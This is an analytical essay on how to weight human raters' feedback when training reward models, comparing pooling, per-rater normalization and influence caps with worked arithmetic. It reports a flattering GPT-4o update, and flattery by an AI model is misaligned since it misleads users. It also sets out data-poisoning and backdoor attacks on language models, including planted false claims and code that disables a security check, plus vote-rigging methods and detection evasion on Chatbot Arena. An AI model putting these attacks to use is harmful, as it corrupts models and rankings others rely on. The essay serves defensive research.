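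*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. When the company first reviewed its raters on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about 20 of them had produced about 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic evaluated only these prolific raters, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, to choose which ones to keep working with. Producing more data therefore got a rater considered for further work and, because every comparison counted equally, also gave them more weight in training.

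The select group later numbered around 30, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, a freelancing site. The Mechanical Turk raters usually produced 80 to 85 per cent of the group's comparisons each week, so each had, on average, between four and six times the weight of an Upwork rater. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the Mechanical Turk raters choosing to do more work and to a pay structure that rewarded quick conversations. Anthropic does not seem to have given their opinions more weight on purpose.

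When a few people supply most of the comparisons, their preferences can differ from the wider population's by chance. Suppose 20 raters each supply 4 per cent of the comparisons and a large crowd supplies the rest. If 60 per cent of people prefer X, X still loses the pooled count whenever nine or fewer of the 20 prefer it, which happens about one time in eight. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people wouldn't make this less likely.

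OpenAssistant, an open-source project, drew on a much larger group. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers wrote messages, labelled them and ranked replies. They produced 461,292 quality ratings, an average of about 34 each, but a small number of power users contributed a significant part of the dataset. The website encouraged heavy participation with points, levels and daily leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of the most active users. They also say that some users may have entered data with automated tools, so some of the most active users could have been running scripts.

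OpenAssistant did limit a power user's influence in one way, by having several volunteers rank the replies to each prompt and merging their rankings. It used a variant of Tideman's voting method, also called ranked pairs, which counts how many people prefer each reply to each of the others. The method then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle. If two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged ranking is A, B, C.

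A power user therefore can't outvote everyone else on one prompt by submitting more rankings, but can still vote on far more prompts than anyone else. Merging also discards the third person's disagreement. A reward model trained on the separate rankings would have had data in which A beat B two times in three, and it would have ordered the replies by how often each one wins, much as a Borda count does.

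Older studies of crowd work found the same concentration. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed millions of submissions from Mechanical Turk. The busiest 20 per cent of workers did 91.8 per cent of the image descriptions, 90.9 per cent of the question-and-answer pairs and 88.9 per cent of the checks of those pairs. For the image descriptions, the busiest 1 per cent, about 27 people, did roughly a quarter of the tasks and each put in an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

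Hata and colleagues also surveyed people who had done at least 100 tasks and found that they were older and more often female than the workforce as a whole. This skew probably had little effect on whether a description matched its picture. In a dataset about tone or politics, it would be a good reason to suspect that the covariance isn't zero.

These figures date from 2016 to 2023. A developer who recruits raters can avoid the problem by giving each of them a similar quota. PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset of people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, is close to this arrangement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pairs of similar prompts from the dataset, and between 90 and 100 of the 100 raters had rated both prompts in each pair. The two averages are almost the same when nearly all raters rate nearly all the prompts.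 Clicks from the public have no quotas, so a developer who uses them still has to choose between the two averages.

### A small check of the two weightings

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the two weightings, but on a different question. They found 44 cases in PRISM, the public collection of rated conversations, where a rater had scored the same response to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases by likely cause and averaged the gaps in two ways.

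| Likely cause of the gap | Cases | Average gap, equal weight per case | Average gap, equal weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 34.96 | 33.17 |

The two averages differ by less than half a point in every category, so Ghafouri and colleagues reported only the per-case figures in their main results. The overall averages differ more, by 1.8 points, and in the opposite direction, probably because a few raters had several cases each, mostly in the category with the largest gaps. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100, giving three pairwise gaps of 40, 50 and 90. Weighting raters equally replaces these gaps with their average, 60. A check within categories can miss such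 a shift because it doesn't show how raters with many cases affect the mix of categories.

The result is reassuring about the statistic that Ghafouri and colleagues wanted to report, but we can learn very little from it about reward models. The gaps measure how much people contradict themselves, not which response they prefer. Busy and occasional raters could be equally inconsistent and still prefer opposite responses. The sample is also tiny, and a category with one case can't show a difference.

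The question seems to deserve a proper test because, in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Inconsistent rating can look like random noise and still go together with a definite opinion. If the busiest raters in a dataset were also the least consistent, and the same pattern held, pooled training would produce a reward model more tolerant of harmful requests than the average rater is.

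Researchers could test this directly by training two reward models on the same comparisons, one with each weighting, and counting how often they rank new pairs of responses differently. They could use PRISM, which records which rater made each comparison. If the two models rarely differed, the choice of weighting would matter mainly as a defence against attacks.

### When pooling is the better choice

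Pooling gives every comparison full weight, whereas weighting raters equally loses some precision when raters largely agree. Pooling also lets a developer train on anonymous clicks, because it doesn't require linking each click to an account, as per-rater normalization does.

Pooling suits questions that have a right answer. If raters are judging whether a program runs or a historical date is correct, they are all looking for the same answer, and there is no reason to count a careful rater's thousandth judgement less than the first. Hata and colleagues found little sign that repetition makes people careless. Workers who did at least 100 image-description tasks started at 97.9 per cent accuracy on average and finished at 96.6 per cent.

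If a rater with a persistent misconception submits a thousand ratings that all repeat the same mistake, pooling gives that mistake a thousand times the weight it would have had from someone who rated once. If most raters share the mistake, neither pooled nor per-user weighting helps. Bai and colleagues noticed, for instance, that their raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

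There is also good evidence that pooled training works. Anthropic gave all comparisons equal weight, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. But this is weak evidence that pooled training represents people in general, because the judges were crowdworkers too. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Bai and colleagues say that their reward scores should predict what users will prefer, provided the crowdworkers represent those users well, which an evaluation by the same crowd can't show.

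### Who is owed an equal say

Whether a developer owes each rater equal weight depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the second, evidence, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

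Coyne focuses mostly on how developers choose, instruct and check raters, but the roles also affect weights. The questions below are based on Coyne's examples.

| Role | Question for raters | Does each person deserve equal weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | No, raters who best match the developer's taste can count more |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | No, accurate raters can count more |
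| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Yes, as in an opinion poll |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election? | Yes, as in a vote |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension, because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. On that view, giving more weight to contractors who ranked many prompts did not wrong those who ranked few. When feedback is used as evidence of a community's views, equal weight matters for accuracy, because a pollster who interviews one person 500 times still learns only that person's opinion.

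Under authority, equal weight is a matter of fairness, but what counts as equal is less obvious. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature. Each legislator has one vote per bill, so one who attends every session influences more laws than one who rarely attends. By that standard, OpenAssistant's method of one vote per prompt looks fairer than dividing a rater's weight by $n_j$, which weakens each vote from people who vote often. But unlike a vote on one bill, a comparison on one prompt can change a reward model's scores on many others. A rater who votes on thousands of prompts therefore gains influence even over prompts they never saw, so there is still a case for limiting their total weight.

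For raters to have authority, Coyne requires not only that they have equal weight, but also that they be a random or representative sample of the public and that the developer consent to their having this power. OpenAssistant's volunteers would fail the sampling requirement however their ratings were weighted. In the project's survey of 270 contributors, 89 per cent identified as male and the median age was 26.

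Coyne recommends separating the questions and designing a different process for each. A developer could then pool judgements about facts and use per-rater normalization for judgements about offensiveness. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to combine the resulting scores. But no single weighting suits a dataset in which raters judge helpfulness, truth and harm at once. Some raters will be guessing what the company wants while others report their own taste, and the developer can't tell which from the comparisons.

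### Flattery by popular demand

The user clicks that OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering don't fit any of the three roles well. The users weren't applying OpenAI's standards, they weren't a representative sample, and nobody had asked them to decide how the model should behave. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It didn't say whether someone who clicked a hundred times counted more than someone who clicked once, although they would under the simplest method, which is to add up the clicks.

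Giving each user equal weight might not have helped. The covariance formula implies that it would have made the model less flattering only if frequent clickers liked flattery more than other users did. If most people click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their plans, an average over people rewards flattery just as an average over clicks does. A user's thumbs-up for such praise is also poor evidence that the plan was good.

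OpenAI blamed the combined effect of several changes, so it's unclear how much the clicks contributed. These users weren't trying to change the model, but a group that was could coordinate its clicks.

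## Experiments that flood pooled feedback

One ordinary user can teach a small chatbot to accept a false claim by clicking thumbs-up and thumbs-down, if the developer trains on every click equally. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* on two open 7-billion-parameter models, mainly Zephyr. The user could write prompts and rate answers but could not write the answers, so to plant a claim, they had to get the model to produce it some of the time and then reward those answers.

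In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from this user. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for everyone else's feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a separate reward model.

One of the planted claims concerned the "wag", an animal that doesn't exist. The researchers tested the model by asking it to choose between a sentence that described wags as real and one that denied it. Before the attack, it chose the false sentence 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 51 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when the user's prompts had been closer to the later test questions. A model choosing at random would pick the false sentence half the time, so the 51 per cent result means that the feedback only removed the model's preference for the true sentence,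 whereas the 65 per cent result means that it created a preference for the false one.

False financial news did better, at about 81 per cent. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would have noticed nothing.

The effect mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 planted examples in a set of 5,000, it went back to its earlier answers about wags and the news. With 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. The exception was code, where 60 per cent of the model's programs wrongly turned off a security check after 200 planted examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overwrite what it has learned.

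Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. The false claim's rate was 11 per cent in the choice test and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. The KTO figures were 51 and 65 per cent, so it is hard to accept their description of the two results as comparable. The weaker DPO result also matters more here, because DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model and KTO doesn't.

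We don't know how a much larger model would respond to the attack. GPT-5 produced the planted sentences about as often as the attack needed, but the researchers didn't train it on the feedback. Commercial developers may also have filters that outsiders can't examine.

### Why the count matters more than the share

A company with millions of users would rarely get 10 per cent of its feedback from one of them, so Hillel and colleagues tested a smaller share. They mixed 100 planted examples of false financial news with 10,000 clean ones, which made the attacker's share about 1 per cent. The model still chose the false claim 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without any planted examples. Across their experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share.

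One hypothesis is that the planted examples all push the model in the same direction, while clean feedback on other topics pushes it in unrelated directions. For example, ten thousand honest ratings of recipes and essays would do little to correct a planted claim about the stock market.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result in a simple case. Let $\Delta$ be the score of a false claim minus the score of the true one. An attacker submits $k$ comparisons in favour of the false claim, and honest raters submit $h$ comparisons in favour of the true one. Honest raters also submit $N$ comparisons on other subjects, which we assume don't affect $\Delta$. As in the earlier example with responses X and Y, the reward model's prediction settles at the false claim's share of the comparisons between the two:

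$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{k}{k+h}.$$

The result is the same whether $N$ is a thousand or a million. If $k$ is 100 and 100 honest comparisons address the same claim, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer the truth or the falsehood. With only 5 honest comparisons, it predicts that a rater will prefer the falsehood 95 per cent of the time. For an invented animal, $h$ is zero, and the false claim's lead keeps growing until training stops or something else limits it.

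In a real network, different subjects share parameters, so clean feedback on one subject has some effect on others. But the formula suggests that a claim no honest rater has judged should be much easier to shift than one that thousands have judged.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern at an earlier stage of training. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035 per cent of the text for the smallest models and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

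They repeated the test on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers. This time the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack needed about as many planted examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

A trigger phrase is close to the ideal case for an attacker, because honest data never contain it and so never contradict the planted documents. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's opinion of a well-known politician would have to overcome much more contradictory data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test preference feedback, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Even so, both groups reached the same conclusion about numbers, using different methods and kinds of data.

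If that conclusion holds for reward models, collecting more feedback is a poor defence against flooding. Limiting each rater to a fixed share of the dataset would also be a mistake, because the limit would rise as the dataset grew. A limit of 0.1% would allow each rater 2 examples in a dataset of 2,000 but 1,000 in a dataset of a million.

### Rigging a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It pools the votes and fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model. The effect of fake votes is easier to see in these scores than in a reward model, which is more complex because it has to score any text. In January 2025, two research groups separately simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes, without affecting the real ranking.

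In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers 95 per cent of the time, an accuracy they had shown to be realistic. The attacker voted for or against that model whenever it seemed to appear and abstained otherwise. The table gives some of the results.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Fake votes needed |
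|---|---|---|
| 4th to 5th | 19,307 | 163 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 |
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 |
| 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 |

Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. The 163 votes that pushed the fourth model down were about 0.01 per cent of the site's 1.7 million votes, but 0.8 per cent of the votes on that model. Most of the site's votes were about other models and did little to protect it. The gap between neighbouring models also mattered, which is probably why the fourth and fifth changed places so easily.

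Arena chooses the models at random, so the attacker had to go through about 10,000 rounds to cast those 163 votes, and about 206,000 rounds to move the fifth model to first place.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can also use rounds in which the target model doesn't appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. For example, if a model ranked just above the target loses to another model, the target may overtake it. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted only on the target raised it by about 4 places on average, while one who used every round raised it by about 10. The second method gained 5 or 6 places even when the target never appeared.

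Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but most of their experiments used 20,000. Their count isn't comparable with Huang's because it includes every round in which the attacker could have voted.

When Min and colleagues added up to 100,000 votes from ordinary users, the target of the rigging lost only about one of the places it had gained. A reward model also links the scores of things that nobody compared directly, but it does so through the wording of the responses rather than a chain of match-ups. It may therefore be open to the same indirect rigging, but neither group tested that.

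### Detecting the rigged votes

Both groups tried to detect their own simulated attackers, and those who kept casting the same vote were the easiest to detect. Min and colleagues discarded an account's next 200 votes whenever it had cast the same vote 100 times in a row, which removed 80 per cent of the gain from the simplest strategy.

Huang and colleagues instead compared each account's votes with what an ordinary user would likely choose. This caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include their target. It didn't catch those who followed the public ranking on those pairs, because their votes looked normal. Arena could publish a slightly wrong ranking and watch for accounts that followed its mistakes. That worked better as the mistakes grew, but it would also have given honest readers the wrong ranking.

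Another defence filters votes instead of accounts. Min and colleagues discarded votes for a model that was unlikely to win according to the existing scores. At the strictest setting, which discarded a vote whenever the loser had more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, their best attack strategies still gained at least 6 places. The filter also removes honest votes. If one model really beats another 71 per cent of the time, the filter discards all the honest votes for the weaker model, so the stronger one appears never to lose to it.

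None of these defences has to stop every fake vote if it makes the attack too expensive. Huang and colleagues write the cost as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{q} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}},$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds, $q$ is the number that one account can complete before the site stops it, and the three costs are for an account, for a round and for learning to recognise the target. With no defences, one account is enough, rounds are almost free and the total is about $440. If the site stops each account after 100 rounds, the 10,000 rounds in the easiest case take 100 accounts. What those accounts cost then matters more than anything else.

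### What Arena does now

Before either study, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers to add a login and a check that visitors are human. At that time, Arena knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking.

Arena has tightened its filters since then. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns in September 2025. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently and extended the removal of duplicate votes to its image and video rankings. This changed the rankings very little, perhaps because there was little rigging to find or because the filters missed it. In March 2026 it limited votes on a video to the person who wrote the prompt. Previously, other members of its Discord community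 could vote too.

Arena still pools votes. In its *FAQ*, it invites people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes reweighting that corrects for how often the site shows each model. Neither document mentions weighting or limiting votes by how often a person votes. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some of its scores for biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation. It could add a correction for heavy voters in much the same way.

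The ranking is also worth more to an attacker than it was in 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's evaluation business has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena (2026) reports a total of more than 82 million votes, almost 50 times as many as in the simulations.

That growth protects a new model less than it seems to, because the site can list a model after 1,000 votes. If a new model has won half of its 1,000 votes against opponents whose scores are already settled, a hundred fake wins raise its record to 600 out of 1,100 and its score by about 32 points on the usual Elo scale. After 100,000 votes, the same hundred would add about a third of a point. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

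Arena now also uses the votes, millions of them, to train a reward model. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), the site has used the reward model since July 30, 2026, to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena found that these rankings correlated at more than 0.98 with the rankings from live votes. It discusses the difficulties of changing tastes, ties and long conversations, but not heavy or fake raters. The correlation is good evidence that the reward model predicts voters' preferences, but it can't show that the votes are honest, because a reward model trained on rigged votes could match a rigged ranking just as well.

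### What equal weight per rater would change

In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, one user supplied 200 of the 2,000 examples, giving them 10 per cent of the pooled weight. The clean data didn't come from identified users, but suppose 600 people supplied the other 1,800 examples, 3 each. Giving every rater equal total weight would then cut the attacker's share by a factor of 60, to 1/601, or about 0.17 per cent.

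The earlier formula suggests that the attack could still succeed. When no honest rater has judged the claim, no feedback opposes the attack, and even a small weight can move the score a long way if training continues for long enough. The outcome depends on how strongly training resists change.

We can see this by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss, which pulls the two claims back towards equal scores. If the attacker's total weight is $W$ and nobody else judges the claim, the score settles where

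$$W\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \lambda\,\Delta.$$

When the weights of all raters are scaled to add up to 2,000, $W$ is 200 under pooling and about 3.3 when each rater has equal weight. The table gives the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the false claim, where 50 per cent means the attack had no effect.

| Penalty | Pooled | Equal weight per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\lambda = 10$) | 89% | 54% |
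| Weak ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 99.7% | 92% |

Equal weights almost neutralise the attack when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, the attacker still wins easily after losing more than 98 per cent of their weight. If one honest rater among the 600 spent all 3 of their examples on the same claim and chose the truth, they would have as much weight as the attacker, and the result would be 50 per cent at either penalty. Under pooling, the attacker would outweigh that person by 200 to 3.

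A neural network is more complicated than a model with one score and one penalty. A total weight of 3.3 equals about three ordinary examples, far fewer than the 100 that were enough for Hillel and colleagues or the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. But 200 examples with reduced weight may not have the same effect as three at full weight. Souly and colleagues found that planted examples worked less well when many of them fell in the same training step, and they suspect that a model has to be trained on them over a certain number of separate steps. Reducing each example's weight doesn't change the number of steps.

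Neither group tried per-rater weights, so their results don't show how well such weights withstand flooding. Researchers could test this by adding planted claims to the PRISM experiment suggested earlier, which trains one reward model with each weighting. The test would take little compute, since each of Hillel's training runs took less than an hour on a single high-end chip. Researchers should also vary how many honest raters have judged the planted claim, because that number could affect the results more than the weights do.

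The arithmetic is more dependable on a leaderboard. If honest visitors to Arena cast 8 votes each on average, and every account had equal weight, each account would count for about 8 ordinary votes, however many it cast. Matching the effect of the 163 votes that moved the fourth model down would then take about 20 accounts instead of one.

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could adapt in the same way. With 67 accounts submitting 3 examples each, they would regain 10 per cent of the weight. With 200 accounts submitting one each, they would have 25 per cent, more than pooling gave them.

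## Equal weight per rater and influence caps

Under per-rater normalization, an attacker gains influence by splitting a flood among accounts with one comparison each. An influence cap removes that advantage because each comparison has full weight until the rater reaches the cap, after which the rater's total weight stops growing.

Pooling, normalization and capping all minimize a loss of the form $L = \sum_j w_j \sum_k \ell_{jk}$, and differ only in the weight $w_j$ they give each of rater $j$'s $n_j$ comparisons.

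| Scheme | Weight of each comparison, $w_j$ | Rater's total weight, $n_j w_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $1$ | $n_j$ |
| Per-rater normalization | $1/n_j$ | $1$ |
| Cap of $c$ | $\min(1,\ c/n_j)$ | $\min(n_j,\ c)$ |

With a cap of 20, a rater with 5 comparisons has a total weight of 5, while a rater with 2,000 has a total weight of 20, so each of their comparisons has a weight of 0.01. A cap of 1 is the same as per-rater normalization, and a cap above the number of comparisons from the most active rater is the same as pooling, so a developer can use the cap to choose any balance between the two methods.

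The same formula appears in other fields. Ghosh and colleagues show that under ScaledUserProp, the fraud-proof royalty rule, each stream counts for $\min(\gamma, 1/T_j)$. Up to a constant factor, this caps each listener at $1/\gamma$ streams, or 33.3 in the earlier example with four listeners. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) gave each user a weight of $\min(n_j/c, 1)$ when training a next-word prediction model. A royalty platform's $\gamma$ is determined by the fixed pot it has to pay out, but a reward model has no such pot, so its developer has to choose $c$ on other grounds.

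### Putting the weights into training

A developer can multiply each comparison's loss by its weight, or leave the losses unchanged and adjust how often each comparison is sampled in training. In the second method, the developer draws a rater at random, with probability proportional to $\min(n_j, c)$, and then draws one of that rater's comparisons. The chance of drawing any particular comparison is proportional to $\min(n_j, c)/n_j$, which is $w_j$. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, point out this equivalence for normalization, which they describe as "one person, one voice".

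Normalising the weights within each training batch can undo them. Models train on small batches of comparisons, and Sana and colleagues divide the weighted losses in each batch by the sum of that batch's weights, which keeps the training steps a similar size. This probably did no harm in their experiment, where batches had about 33 comparisons and the average rater had supplied 41 out of 57,750. But suppose one account submits 9,000 comparisons, 100 honest raters submit 10 each, and each batch has 8 comparisons. The account should have 1/101 of the weight, but about 43 per cent of batches will contain only its comparisons. In those batches, dividing by the sum cancels out the tiny weights and leaves a full-sized step, so the account ends up with about 43 per cent of the influence. Dividing by a fixed number instead prevents this, as does drawing a rater first and then one of that rater's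 comparisons.

Drawing raters first may have another advantage against planted claims. In the *LLM Hypnosis* example with 600 honest raters, the attacker would come up only about three times in 2,000 draws of raters. The average pull on the model is the same as with weighted losses, but sampling should be the stronger defence if Souly and colleagues are right that the number of separate training steps matters. The experiments covered here did not test this.

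### What equal weight costs in precision

Suppose 90 raters make 10 comparisons each and 10 raters make 910 each, which gives 10,000 in total. If all the comparisons are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average of them has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w^2 / (\sum w)^2$, with the sums taken over comparisons. A plain average of $N$ comparisons has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be just as precise:

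$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j n_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j n_j w_j^2}.$$

At the other extreme, a rater's comparisons all repeat one opinion, and the data contain only 100 independent opinions with weights $W_j = n_j w_j$. The same argument gives the effective number of raters:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j W_j\right)^2}{\sum_j W_j^2}.$$

With a cap of 50, the total weight is $90 \times 10 + 10 \times 50 = 1{,}400$. The squared weights of the comparisons sum to $900 + 9{,}100 \times (50/910)^2 \approx 927$, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $1{,}400^2/927$, or about 2,110. The raters' squared totals sum to $90 \times 10^2 + 10 \times 50^2 = 34{,}000$, so $R_{\text{eff}}$ is about 58. The last two columns of the table give the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimated share of people who prefer response X to response Y when the two are equally popular.

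| Scheme | Effective comparisons | Effective raters | Error if comparisons are independent | Error if each rater always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 10,000 | 12 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Cap of 50 | 2,110 | 58 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Per-rater normalization | 1,110 | 100 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Normalization reduces the effective number of comparisons by almost nine tenths but adds only one percentage point of error. Pooling adds more than nine points when raters have fixed opinions, because its effective sample is 12 people.

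Most data lie somewhere between the extremes. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of raters' individual rates of choosing X, and $\sigma^2$ is now the variance within one rater's answers, the estimate has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

In this example, pooling is the most precise when $\tau$ is below about 4 percentage points, the cap is best between 4 and 12, and normalization is best above 12. $\tau$ can reach 12 without much disagreement. If half the raters choose X 35 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 65 per cent of the time, $\tau$ is 15. These figures assume that activity and opinion are unrelated. If they are related, pooling also has the bias described earlier.

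The formulas describe a single question that everyone answers, so they may overstate how well normalization works on a real dataset. The ten busy raters may have judged thousands of prompts that nobody else saw. Normalization gives each of those comparisons a weight of 1/910, so the reward model could learn very little about those prompts.

*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, by Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument for the cap. It shows that when a method has to add noise in proportion to the largest weight of any user, the weights that estimate an average most precisely always take the form of a cap. Equal weights waste the least information, so the best scheme under a limit weights comparisons equally for everyone below it and divides the limit evenly among the comparisons of each user above it. A cap therefore keeps the largest effective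 number of comparisons of any scheme that holds a single account to a given share of the total. In the example, the largest share is 9.1 per cent under pooling, 3.6 per cent with the cap of 50 and 1 per cent under normalization.

Many developers would find it simpler to delete everything a rater submits beyond the limit. In the example, deleting down to 50 comparisons per rater leaves 1,400, whereas the cap gives the precision of 2,110 comparisons. Epasto and colleagues prove that, for a plain average, the best deletion limit gives at most four times the variance of the best weights. For regression the gap has no upper bound, because deletion ignores which data points are informative. On a set of drug reviews, at their strictest privacy setting, the average squared error was 24.8 with the best deletion limit and 3.1 with weights tailored to each data point. They assume that all users' data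 come from the same distribution, so their results don't cover raters who disagree.

### What a flood costs the attacker

Suppose 1,000 honest raters each give 10 ratings comparing responses A and B, and 700 of them always favour A. An attacker wants B to tie with A.

Under pooling, A leads by 7,000 ratings to 3,000, so the attacker needs 4,000 ratings, and a single account can supply them. Under normalization, A leads by 700 raters to 300, so the attacker needs 400 accounts, but each needs only one rating. With a cap of 20 ratings per account, the honest raters are all below the cap and A still leads by 4,000 ratings, so the attacker needs 200 accounts with 20 ratings each.

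Let an account cost $a$ and a rating cost $b$. The last two columns of the table set $b = 1$ and compare cheap accounts with expensive ones.

| Scheme | Accounts | Ratings | Cost | Cost if $a = 5$ | Cost if $a = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 4,000 | $a + 4000b$ | 4,005 | 4,100 |
| Normalization | 400 | 400 | $400a + 400b$ | 2,400 | 40,400 |
| Cap of 20 | 200 | 4,000 | $200a + 4000b$ | 5,000 | 24,000 |
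| Cap of 10 | 400 | 4,000 | $400a + 4000b$ | 6,000 | 44,000 |
| Normalization, minimum of 10 ratings | 400 | 4,000 | $400a + 4000b$ | 6,000 | 44,000 |

Normalization is cheaper to attack than pooling when $399a < 3600b$, that is, when an account costs less than about nine ratings. This can happen on a site that hands out accounts freely but slows down rating, for instance by making people solve a puzzle before each rating. If a script can rate at almost no cost, even a cheap account costs more than nine ratings, and normalization withstands flooding much better than pooling.

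A cap of 10, the number of ratings each honest rater gives, is the hardest to attack, whatever accounts and ratings cost. Lowering the cap reduces the weight of honest and fake accounts equally, so the attacker still needs 400 accounts but fewer ratings from each. Raising it gives each fake account more potential weight but adds none to the honest raters, who have no more ratings to count. Normalization with a minimum of 10 ratings has the same effect here, because every account that counts has given the same number of ratings.

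### When the attacker concentrates on one question

Honest raters usually spread their ratings over many subjects, while an attacker can put all of theirs on one. Suppose each of the 1,000 raters compares A with B once and gives the other 9 ratings to unrelated responses. Normalization then gives each honest verdict on A and B a weight of one tenth, so A's lead of 400 verdicts shrinks to 40. An attacker can cancel that lead with 40 fake accounts that each submit a single rating, which counts at full weight.

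A cap of 10 leaves the honest verdicts at full weight, but it also lets each fake account rate the same pair 10 times, so 40 accounts are enough again. The developer can fix this by accepting only one rating per account on each pair. The attacker then needs 400 accounts under pooling or a cap of 10, but still only 40 under normalization.

Dividing by $n_j$ makes a rater's opinion on one subject count for less whenever that rater also rates another, which is a real weakness. A minimum of 10 ratings fixes this if the one-rating rule also applies, since each fake account then has to put nine tenths of its weight elsewhere. But an attacker can get around the one-rating rule by submitting the same claim under many differently worded prompts, because a reward model will generalise from one to the next. A limit on each rater's total influence is therefore still necessary.

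### Uneven activity and minimum requirements

The best cap is less obvious when honest raters differ in activity. Return to the case where everyone rates only A and B, but let half the raters give 2 ratings each and the other half 18. In each half, 70 per cent favour A. If $d$ is A's lead as a fraction of raters, here 0.4, an attacker facing a cap of $c$ needs

$$d\sum_j \min\left(1,\frac{n_j}{c}\right)\ \text{accounts and}\quad d\sum_j \min(n_j, c)\ \text{ratings}.$$

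| Scheme | Accounts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 4,000 |
| Normalization | 400 | 400 |
| Cap of 2 | 400 | 800 |
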